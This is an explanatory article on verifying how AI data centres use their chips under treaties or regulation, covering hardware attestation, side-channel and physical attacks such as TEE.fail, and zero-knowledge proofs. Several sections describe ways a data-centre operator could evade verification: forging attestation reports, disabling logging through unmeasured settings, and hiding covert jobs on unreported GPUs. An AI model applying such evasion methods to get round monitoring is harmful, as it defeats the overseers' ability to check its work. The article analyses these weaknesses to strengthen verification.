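# Combining hardware, cryptographic and external-measurement checks on AI computing: trust assumptions and failure modes

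## What is being checked, by whom, and what they must trust

In AI compute verification, an outside party checks what an AI data centre has computed. The data centre holds thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which its operator uses to train AI models or to run finished models for users, which is called inference. An observer outside the building can estimate how many chips it holds and how much electricity it draws. It is much harder to tell whether the operator used those chips last month to answer customers' questions or to train a model that some rule forbids. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the term "verification mechanism" for any tool or procedure that makes one party more confident that another is complying, usually by catching breaches.

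Possible agreements between governments have made the subject more pressing. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it had begun. In remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), he spoke of a channel for warnings about serious incidents and of shared practices for testing models before release, but did not mention checks on each other's data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that September's limited results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Researchers have drafted far more ambitious agreements, and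 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight such proposals.

### Prover and verifier

Writers on the subject borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the monitored hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier is the outside party that checks those claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover may be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Under some treaties, each state would be both prover and verifier, since it would have to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

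A verifier fears being deceived, and a prover fears theft, because inspectors with enough access to a data centre to settle a dispute can also see the model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone who copies them can run), the training code and the customers' data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya designs for the worst case on both sides. He assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, and that the verifier is another such alliance, hoping to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data.

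Giving inspectors full access would deal with deception by the prover but make it easy to steal the prover's secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements. The verifier may also have secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test that probes what a model knows about biological weapons. The test itself may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that sees the questions beforehand can prepare a model that passes the test but defeats its purpose.

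### Accuracy, compliance, completeness

The verifier starts with a declaration from the company being checked. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of a company that declares that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs only runs inference for a certain set of models. The company backs this with a log. An entry in the log records that a given server ran model M on data X at a given time and produced outputs Y, with hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) in place of the confidential material.

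A verifier needs to check whether the prover's declaration is accurate, whether the declared work obeys the rule, and whether the declaration is complete. The declaration is inaccurate if the prover ran a different model from the one in the log, or overstated how much computing a job needed so that the surplus could be used for something else. An accurate log can still record a violation that the prover hopes nobody will notice, such as the release of a model that lacked a required approval. The declaration is incomplete if the hardware also ran covert compute, meaning work that appears nowhere in the log.

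Baker and colleagues divide the problem in nearly the same way. Their subgoal 1.A is accuracy and 1.B is compliance. They split completeness by where the undeclared work ran. Subgoal 2.A covers undeclared use of data centres that the verifier knows about, and 2.B covers use of data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it does not know about. If all declared work complies and there is no undeclared work, then all work complies.

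Unlike accuracy and the other properties, completeness cannot be checked by examining individual log entries, because covert compute has none. The verifier instead has to reason about the hardware as a whole and put an upper limit on how much compute remains unexplained.

Even that is not enough for the 2.B problem, because instruments attached to known chips cannot detect a building that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden capacity as a separate task, and they expect it to become unmanageable before the other tasks do as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones.

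The subgoals also help identify a scheme's weak point, because a prover that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of them and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Suppose a verifier would catch 99% of false log entries and 95% of rule-breaking entries, but only 20% of covert jobs on known machines. The scheme then has roughly a 20% chance of detecting cheating. Baker and colleagues note that this rule of thumb ignores a prover that combines small violations under each subgoal.

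### Three families of method

One family of checks relies on reports signed by the chips themselves. Many recent processors include a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report what software the machine loaded. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the result with a key that chains back to a secret the manufacturer built into the silicon. This signed report, called an attestation, lets a remote verifier compare the hash with that of software it has already reviewed.

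Cryptographic methods work on the records of the computation. A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so a prover that hands over commitments as the work runs cannot later change the log without detection. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything else about the private inputs. Another method is re-execution, in which someone reruns a piece of the declared work on committed inputs and compares the result with the claimed one.

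Outside measurement uses instruments that are physically separate from the chips. A network tap copies the traffic on a data link for recording or checking. A meter on the power feed records how much electricity the machines draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also mentions antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the racks. These readings reach the verifier without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls, and technicians could fit such sensors to existing data centres.

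People can supply evidence too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists human-led audits alongside software and hardware mechanisms. Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' combined design are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

### Trust assumptions

Each of these methods relies on trust assumptions, which are statements that must be true for the method's result to mean what it seems to mean, but that the method itself does not test.

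For example, a verifier might read a data centre's power meter, find that the energy used matches what the declared work should need, and conclude that nothing else ran. This conclusion holds only if all the electricity passed through the meter and the meter recorded it accurately. If some of the chips draw on an unmetered supply, the reading can still look normal. Kimpson and colleagues include this assumption in their mathematical model as a "trusted meter", meaning that the recorded power differs from the true power only by random noise. They also assume a "trusted declaration", meaning that the declared work really ran, because a meter cannot show what the electricity was used for. The meter lets the verifier rely less on the operator's word and more on the wiring, which is an improvement if the operator would find it harder to tamper with the wiring than to make a false declaration.

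### Three threat models

An assumption's safety depends on who would want to break it and what means they have. Security engineers call a description of this adversary a threat model, and three threat models recur in this field.

In the mildest case, the verifier is a cloud customer who rents machines from an operator that may be dishonest. The customer wants to know that its software runs unaltered and that the operator's staff cannot read its data. According to Gloria Z, the adversary here is a business that wants to cut corners, and TEEs were designed mainly against software attacks, such as those by a system administrator who fully controls the operating system. Locked cages and cameras deter most physical tampering. The chip manufacturer is usually a separate company with its own reputation to protect, so customer and operator can both accept its signature. Completeness hardly matters,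 because the customer has no reason to care what else the operator runs on other machines. Harack judges that confidential computing, the commercial technology built on TEEs, is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, including commercial models. He points to a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on data that each kept private.

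A regulator that oversees an AI company faces a harder task. The company owns the machines and can open them, and completeness now matters a great deal because the regulator is worried about the work that the company left out. But the regulator can usually use the law to demand records, question employees under penalty and impose fines, and the company seldom has much influence over the firm that designed its chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote about treaties, but they expect many of the same mechanisms to work for domestic rules and recommend separate study of less capable adversaries.

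Most of these assurances disappear between rival states. The prover can physically hold the machines for as long as it likes, possibly before any inspector arrives. It has an intelligence service and may have leverage over the manufacturers. A cloud customer can treat the operator, chip supplier and government as parties with different interests, but here they may act as one. Cankaya therefore has neither side trust any information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after an inspection. Harack, who is comfortable with confidential computing for commerce, thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet on current versions against a determined effort by the United States or China. A cloud customer and a treaty inspector can receive technically identical attestations, but only the customer has much reason to believe them.

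### The covert adversary

A rival state is a formidable attacker, but a state that has signed an agreement and wants the others to keep observing it has something to lose. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell gave this kind of attacker a name in their paper "Security Against Covert Adversaries". A covert adversary is willing to cheat only if it expects to escape detection. Cankaya carries the idea over to AI agreements and states the condition that deters such a party:

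*p × L > G*

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss from exposure and *G* the expected gain from cheating. Deterrence requires *p* to exceed *G/L*, so a larger gain requires a higher chance of detection. If a company could earn $10 million by breaking a rule and would lose $200 million in fines and contracts if caught, the chance of detection must be above 5%. If a state believes the gain is as large as the loss, for example because a secret lead in AI would put it beyond the reach of sanctions, even certain detection would not deter it.

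Where the condition can hold, it makes the verifier's task much easier, because a covert attacker must stay hidden every time, whereas an open one can try again after each failure. Suppose a violation requires 5,000 false log entries and the verifier examines one in every thousand entries, chosen at random. The verifier then has about a 0.7% chance of missing the violation, assuming that it recognizes any false entry it examines and that the cheating left entries in the log.

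In practice, a cheating prover acts on its own estimate of *p*, and it can work to improve its odds. Cankaya concedes that a state could build a replica of the monitoring equipment, rehearse attacks on it in secret, and use only those that worked reliably on the real system, but argues that each attack would still have to get past every layer of defence at once. Exposure can also do the prover less harm if it can pass off a suspicious reading as a malfunction.

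### How much hidden computing matters

Cankaya's standard for a verification system is that any evasion must be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. The amount that is too small to matter depends on the rule, and the example of the 10,000-GPU data centre shows how much it varies.

If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the whole site performs 10^19. A prover that hides 1% of this has 10^17 covert operations per second, which total 10^24 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. This example comes from Gloria Z, who rounds the result to about 100 days. She takes 10^24 from what she describes as the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI. The hidden 1% could be a hundred chips running around the clock, or every chip on the site working covertly for some 14 minutes a day. At a more realistic 40% of the chips' full speed, the same total would take about 290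 days. A hundred chips is also well below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to police, which is thousands of high-end chips over several months.

Kimpson and colleagues note that Executive Order 14110 in the United States for a time set a looser threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. With the same hidden 1% of the data centre's capacity, the prover would need almost 32 years to reach that threshold. To enforce a limit of 10^24 operations over a year, the verifier must account for all but about 0.3% of what this data centre could compute, while for a limit of 10^26 more than 30% can go unexplained. A method that can account for 95% of the site's capacity would therefore be more than enough for the looser limit but of little use, by itself, for the stricter one.

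## Chips that report what they run

A chip's signed report is useful to a remote verifier only if the verifier can link it to a specific chip and specific software. Attestation makes this link through a series of steps that begins in the factory.

### From a fused key to a signed report

The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to certify attestation keys, which sign its reports. Certificates link those keys to the manufacturer's root certificate. Gloria Z points out that without the certificates, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the report.

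When the machine starts, it loads its software in stages. Code in the processor's read-only memory loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and other devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, the machine hashes each stage and adds the result to a special register:

*new register value = H(old register value, H(next stage))*

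Here *H* is the hash function. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a change to any stage changes the final value, which is the measurement.

The verifier then sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce, the measurement and its firmware versions into a report and signs it. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware versions have no known flaws, and that the measurement matches software it has already reviewed. If the prover sends an old report from when the machine was behaving properly, the nonce will not match.

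The measured software also needs protection from the operator. Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that the operator controls and that can normally read all of their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the memory but can read only ciphertext. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX, while Intel's older SGX protects a single application.

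### From one processor to a rack of GPUs

GPUs have their own memory, which lies outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has its own fused key and certificate chain. A program in the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's report, and the two processors set up an encrypted connection. ACM Queue explains that the hypervisor cannot read the GPU's memory in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that compares the reports from both processors with known good values. The customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, only after this check. The check typically happens once, at startup.

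The protection can now cover work spread over several GPUs, although older papers say it cannot and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the claim. On H100 and H200 systems, NVIDIA offers a mode that places eight GPUs and four switches inside one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted. The later B200 and B300 encrypt that traffic in hardware for groups of up to eight GPUs. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms having eight-GPU B200 systems working.

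NVIDIA claims that its newest generation, Rubin, offers the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA still described it as a challenge to attest so many devices as one system, in a talk listed in the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). A frontier training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 such racks, and the verifier would have to combine all their reports.

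NVIDIA has also begun to offer protection without a virtual machine. According to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, NVIDIA announced "Confidential Bare Metal" for its existing Grace Blackwell racks on 21 October 2026. The tenant builds and secures the entire software stack, including the host operating system. NVIDIA recommends this kind of arrangement for AI labs on dedicated machines and notes that the tenant's host software and administrators must still be trusted. This suits a lab that wants to keep a cloud company out, but a regulator checking the lab would have to review the lab's whole stack or trust what the lab says about it.

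### What a valid report takes for granted

Engineers call all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold the trusted computing base (TCB). Attestation relies on the TCB and on the people who handle the machine. Its trust assumptions are that:

- nobody but the vendor can certify keys, and the vendor certifies only genuine chips;
- the chip's design is sound, and the factory built that design and nothing else;
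- the firmware isolates and measures the software correctly;
- the measurement covers everything that affects the software's behaviour;
- the measured software does what the verifier believes it does;
- nobody has tampered with the machine physically.

### The vendor's keys

Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies, hold that power for the processors discussed here.

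*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for every processor they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If they do, the US government might obtain that material with a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to disclose the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

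How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. If China were inspecting an American data centre, the company vouching for the chips would answer to the US government. If the United States were inspecting a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA would have little reason to help China cheat, but China would have reason to wonder what else the chips could do. If the data centre used Chinese chips, the United States would have to rely on a vendor that answers to the Chinese government.

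One remedy is to require signatures from several parties, or to use redundant processors from rival suppliers. Another is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives its key from tiny random variations in the silicon, so the vendor does not have to create the key or store a copy. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year research programme to build a signing chip that works this way. Even with such a chip, the verifier would need a trustworthy record of which key belongs to which chip.

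### Design and manufacture

Outsiders know little about how the protected parts of these chips work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together a description of NVIDIA's system from scattered and incomplete documents. The researchers could modify only the GPU's kernel module, the one open-source component, and had to make informed guesses about some parts.

A verifier with the complete design would still need to know that the factory had followed it. According to Ansari, an H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a proposed circuit for checking digital signatures needs about 40,000. A hidden circuit of the same size, which could, for example, substitute a false measurement when it receives a secret signal, would make up one two-millionth of the chip's transistors. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it, because it would do nothing until the signal arrived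 and testers cannot try every possible input.

Inspectors could take chips apart and image their layers, but this destroys the chips and clears only the ones they examined. Suppose 100 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs contain a hidden circuit that inspectors would recognize whenever they saw it. If they destroyed 50 chips chosen at random, they would have about a 60% chance of missing all the altered ones. To cut that to 5%, they would need to destroy about 300. Researchers are working on ways to inspect chips without damaging them.

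Someone could also substitute chips between the factory and the data centre. Ansari describes proposals for a registry that would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, and thinks one could exist fairly soon. It would help a verifier notice missing or unexpected chips, but it would not detect an altered chip with valid papers. An auditor could watch production, but that would help only those who trust the auditor.

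Open designs would remove some of the secrecy. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and begins the measured boot. Gloria Z reports that commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain some open silicon. Engineers from rival states could check the same design for flaws or back doors, as they already can with the Linux kernel. But publishing a design does not prove that a factory built it without additions, or settle who certifies the keys. The rest of the processor, including the circuits that encrypt its memory, may also remain secret.

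### Firmware and side channels

Vendors can update firmware after a chip ships, so firmware flaws are easier to repair than flaws in silicon. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check the signatures on microcode, the code that translates instructions into the processor's internal operations. An attacker could load malicious microcode on machines protected by SEV-SNP. Because microcode runs beneath the software that the boot process measures, malicious microcode could undermine all of those measurements.

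A verifier can respond to such a discovery by rejecting reports from machines with older firmware. Gloria Z thinks the verifier should treat those machines as insecure as soon as a patch appears. The patch does not secure reports that the verifier has already accepted. If the prover knew about the flaw a year earlier, the verifier can no longer rely on the log entries from that year.

Other attacks leave the encryption intact and infer secrets from side channels, such as the time an operation takes or the pattern in which a program uses memory. Spectre and Foreshadow, two well-known examples, exploited the way processors start work on instructions before knowing whether they will need them. TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), recovered users' prompts to language models using only control of the host's software. The leak came from the tokenizer, which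 turns text into numbers before the model processes it. The tokenizer ran on the main processor, so protecting the GPU would not have helped. All three generations of Intel server processors the researchers tested were vulnerable. Intel's threat model excludes such side channels. As a defence, the researchers built a tokenizer whose memory use does not depend on the text.

TDXRay could expose secrets that a verifier sends to the prover's machines, even though it does not forge reports. In Harack's example of a confidential test for knowledge of biological weapons, the prover controls the hypervisor and might be able to read the questions as they arrive.

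### Gaps in the measurement

An adversary can evade attestation without breaking the hash function by changing something the hash leaves out. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private inference system, which handles users' AI requests in confidential virtual machines so that WhatsApp cannot read them. According to Gloria Z, the audit heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and startup arguments can all alter a program's behaviour without changing its code. She thinks gaps like these may be the most likely way for attestation to fail.

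In a data centre under inspection, the program that runs the models might also write the log for the verifier. Suppose this program reads a settings file at startup, and one setting turns logging off. If the measurement covers the program but not the file, the prover can turn logging off and still produce a genuine report with the expected hash.

The operator's own software can introduce a similar gap. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain code that the virtual machine's kernel runs. BadAML, an attack presented at a security conference in 2025, used such code to read and change the virtual machine's private memory. The attack requires control of the host, which the operator always has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google's cloud passes these tables through an unmeasured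 channel and publishes no signed reference values for them. Intel's design can include the tables in the measurement if the operator configures it correctly.

The chip measures software at launch, so a compromised kernel could replace programs or settings afterwards. Tinfoil, which sells private inference, reduces this risk with a measured boot program that runs first, enforces a fixed configuration file and collects the reports from attached GPUs.

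Two models that behave differently could have the same hash if the hashing scheme does not fix the order of the weights, or if it hashes them before the software converts them to a more compact form.

### What the measured software does

A complete measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. This matters little to a cloud customer who wrote the program, but a regulator or treaty inspector has to judge one that the prover wrote.

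Reading the source code helps only if the running program was built from it. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program with an identical hash. Many complex programs do not build this way, so developers often have a service such as GitHub Actions build the program and certify the result. Rival states would then have to trust another American company. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but the Ritual engineer notes that it does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm that the firmware is what Google intended to run but has to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

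Code that inspectors have read may still contain mistakes, and a flaw in the kernel could let the prover disable the log. Developers reduce the risk by removing everything the system does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software. They cannot remove the kernel, because the GPU's driver depends on it.

AI companies may also refuse to show inspectors all their code. Gloria Z thinks companies could perhaps withhold the weights and users' data without much harm to the review, since these are numbers the code operates on. She is less sure that inspectors could judge the software if companies also withheld the model's architecture and other proprietary parts.

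### Physical custody

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the wires between a server's processor and its memory chips. Everything on these wires is encrypted, but the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a poster summarising one of the attacks, explains that Intel's earlier system for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers. Someone who can watch the wires can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them, and someone who can alter the traffic can replay old data.

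| Attack | What the attacker needed | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the memory connection | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | An AMD processor attested a virtual machine with a back door as genuine |
| WireTap | Physical access, equipment costing under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Forged reports that passed Intel's verification software |
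| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the operating system kernel, equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Forged Intel reports, and NVIDIA attestation passed by unprotected workloads |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, wrote on 22 October that the first two attacks did not directly apply to newer DDR5 memory or to Intel's TDX. TEE.fail, an attack that works against both, appeared six days later. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They took a key from a fully patched Intel machine in the highest trust status and could then sign any report they liked. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier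 on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of a three-minute attack.

The researchers took a genuine NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer, used a forged Intel report to present it as their own, and ran AI workloads without any protection. They did not need to break the GPU. They also extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

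Neither Intel nor AMD has offered a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement on the attack, Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and excludes physical attacks of this type from its security commitments. It told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

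The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, which would stop most outsiders but not a prover that owns the data centre. To hide 1% of 10,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs per server, the prover would have to forge reports for 13 servers. Extracting the keys at 15 minutes per server would take a little over three hours once the equipment was working. The prover could then remove the device and keep using the keys, so later inspectors might find nothing attached.

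An ordinary report also does not show where a processor is or who has had access to it. The Ritual engineer notes that a basement machine running Google's published firmware would produce a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Intel has designed an "endorsement" that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. An industry project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a processor is in a provider's facility.

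Under a treaty, inspectors could act as witnesses, since an operator's signature does not help when the operator is the suspect. They could register every processor, watch it go through a factory reset that gives it a new identity, and seal the server. On Intel processors, the reset would invalidate endorsements of the old identity, so keys stolen earlier would no longer pass verification. The verifier would then depend on the seals and on whoever watched them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research. Ansari argues that hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic.

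### One virtual machine, not the whole data centre

Even if all these assumptions hold, a report covers only the virtual machine that produced it. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. Neither could detect the other, because confidential virtual machines are isolated to protect customers from one another.

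NVIDIA already supports several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. On a server with eight GPUs, the prover could run declared work on seven and covert work on the eighth, then submit genuine reports with accurate log entries for the seven and not report the eighth.

The prover could also run undeclared work on the same GPU at a different time. On the H100, an operator can turn the protection on or off with a setting that takes effect after a reset. If the verifier checks only at startup, the prover could shut down the declared job early, run something else overnight, and produce another valid report in the morning.

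More frequent checks would narrow this opening. Gloria Z suggests that requiring every chip in a data centre to attest that it runs approved software might provide completeness within that building. The verifier would have to treat every late or missing report as possible covert compute. It would also need a full list of the chips, because it would not notice missing reports from an unlisted chip.

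A meter inside each chip could instead count all the operations it performs, whichever virtual machine requested them. The H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for such a meter against a determined opponent, because their makers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. He cites an estimate that better hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Detailed counters can also reveal what a program is doing, as the CounterSEVeillance attack on AMD processors showed, so a meter that helps the verifier could leak the prover's secrets.

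### Where attestation is good enough

Commercial cloud customers have much less to fear from these weaknesses. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. An attacker would have to get a device past all of them to attach it to a server's memory, and would probably need accomplices, who might talk. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, describes its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She thinks a cloud company would be foolish to steal from its customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

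Commercial demand also funds improvements. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for private AI services built on confidential virtual machines, in which the user's own software checks the attestation before sending any data. In NVIDIA's tests of a large Qwen model on B300 hardware, the protection reduced throughput by only 1% to 7.5%. Gloria Z expects companies to keep finding and fixing the easier flaws, but sees little commercial reason for them to defend against a hostile state.

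A company under a domestic regulator could buy the equipment for the TEE.fail attack, but its engineers would risk prosecution. With sealed servers and unannounced visits, attestation could give the regulator useful evidence that the company described its declared work accurately and that the work followed the rules. The regulator would still need another way to look for covert compute.

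## Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An attestation depends on the vendor's keys and on who has had physical access to the chip. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs avoid both dependencies because a verifier can check them on its own computer with software it wrote itself. They do rely on assumptions about mathematics and code, and producing the proofs takes far more computation than producing a signed report.

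### What a commitment fixes

The operator of the 10,000-GPU data centre can commit to its log by giving the verifier a hash of it. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so the hash of an altered log would not match the one the verifier holds, a property cryptographers call binding.

A commitment should also be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash can fail to do this. If an entry names one of ten possible models, the verifier can hash all ten candidate entries and see which one matches. The operator prevents this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

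With one hash for the whole log, the operator would have to reveal everything to prove a single entry. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. For four entries:

*a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)*

*p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)*

*root = H(p, q)*

The operator hands over only the root. If the verifier later asks for the third entry, the operator reveals *e₃* together with *d* and *p*. The verifier computes *c*, then *q*, then the root, and compares it with the root it already holds. The other three entries stay hidden. For a log of about a million entries, the operator would send 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

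None of this shows that the entries are true. If *e₃* records an approved model when the server ran a forbidden one, the operator can still hash the false entry, and the verifier's check will succeed. The commitment only stops the operator from changing the entry later, for example after learning which entries the verifier wants to see. An operator that delivers each day's root at midnight can rewrite that day's log until then. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), a proposal from June 2026, warns that a company that produces all the commitments itself could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations" that never took place.

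### The statement behind a proof of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that committed data has some property without opening the commitment. For inference, the operator proves this statement:

*I know a private w such that C(x, w) = y*

Here *C* is the computation that the model's architecture prescribes, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the output and *w* is the set of weights. The statement alone would be nearly worthless, because a prover could choose weights afterwards to produce any answer it wanted. The operator therefore commits to its weights in advance and proves that *w* matches the commitment. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the verifier holds the architecture, prompt, output, commitment and proof, but never sees the weights. The verifier learns that the same weights produced every answer, but not that a regulator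 approved those weights, unless an inspector examined them when the operator made the commitment.

A proof system is sound if a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Cryptographers call it complete if an honest prover can always get a true statement accepted. Here, "completeness" means only that an operator's declarations leave out no work.

Before proving anything, the operator must turn the neural network into a circuit, a long list of equations between whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), a study of proof costs, outlines the process. The software scales and rounds each weight, so that 0.7312 might become 731, and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Every multiplication and addition becomes an equation that the numbers must satisfy. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 10^13 multiply-and-add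 operations on a 2,048-token input (a token is a word or part of one), far too many for the verifier to check individually.

Most of these operations belong to matrix multiplications, whose entries are long sums of products. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a low-degree polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random number. A prover with a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. That polynomial is very unlikely to pass, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points and the verifier picks from a field that may contain about 2^256 numbers. The last round leaves a claim about the committed weights at one random point, and the prover opens the commitment there.

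Some parts of a network, such as its activation functions, are not made of additions and multiplications. For these, prover and verifier agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, rely on the following identity:

*Σ 1/(X + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + tⱼ)*

The *s* values are the ones the computation used, the *t* values are the table's entries, and each *m* counts how often the computation used an entry. If the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the computation used 1, 1 and 3, the counts 2, 0 and 1 make the two sides equal. If the computation had used a 5, no counts would make them equal. The verifier tests the equation at a single random *X*.

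The attention step in a language model applies a function called softmax to a whole row of numbers at once, and no table could list every possible row. So Sun and colleagues split each number into digits, look up the exponential of each part, and multiply the results, which works because exp(*a* + *b*) = exp(*a*) × exp(*b*). They then check that each output row adds up to one, as softmax requires.

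### What proofs cost

Checking a proof takes much less time than producing it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues produced proofs smaller than 200 kilobytes, which a verifier could check in one to three seconds. Producing the proof for one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 0.39 seconds per token.

That figure covers reading a prompt, but a model normally makes another pass for each token it writes. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate proof for each pass by proving the whole generated sequence together. Its fastest results on a single machine were 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, which is about a fiftieth the size of the model Sun and colleagues used. Spreading the work over several machines raised throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute.

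| Work proved | Model | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Sun and colleagues |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 7 billion parameters | About 25.5 minutes, extrapolated from one layer | Xia and colleagues |
| Generated text | 270 million parameters | 86 tokens per minute | Gailly and colleagues |
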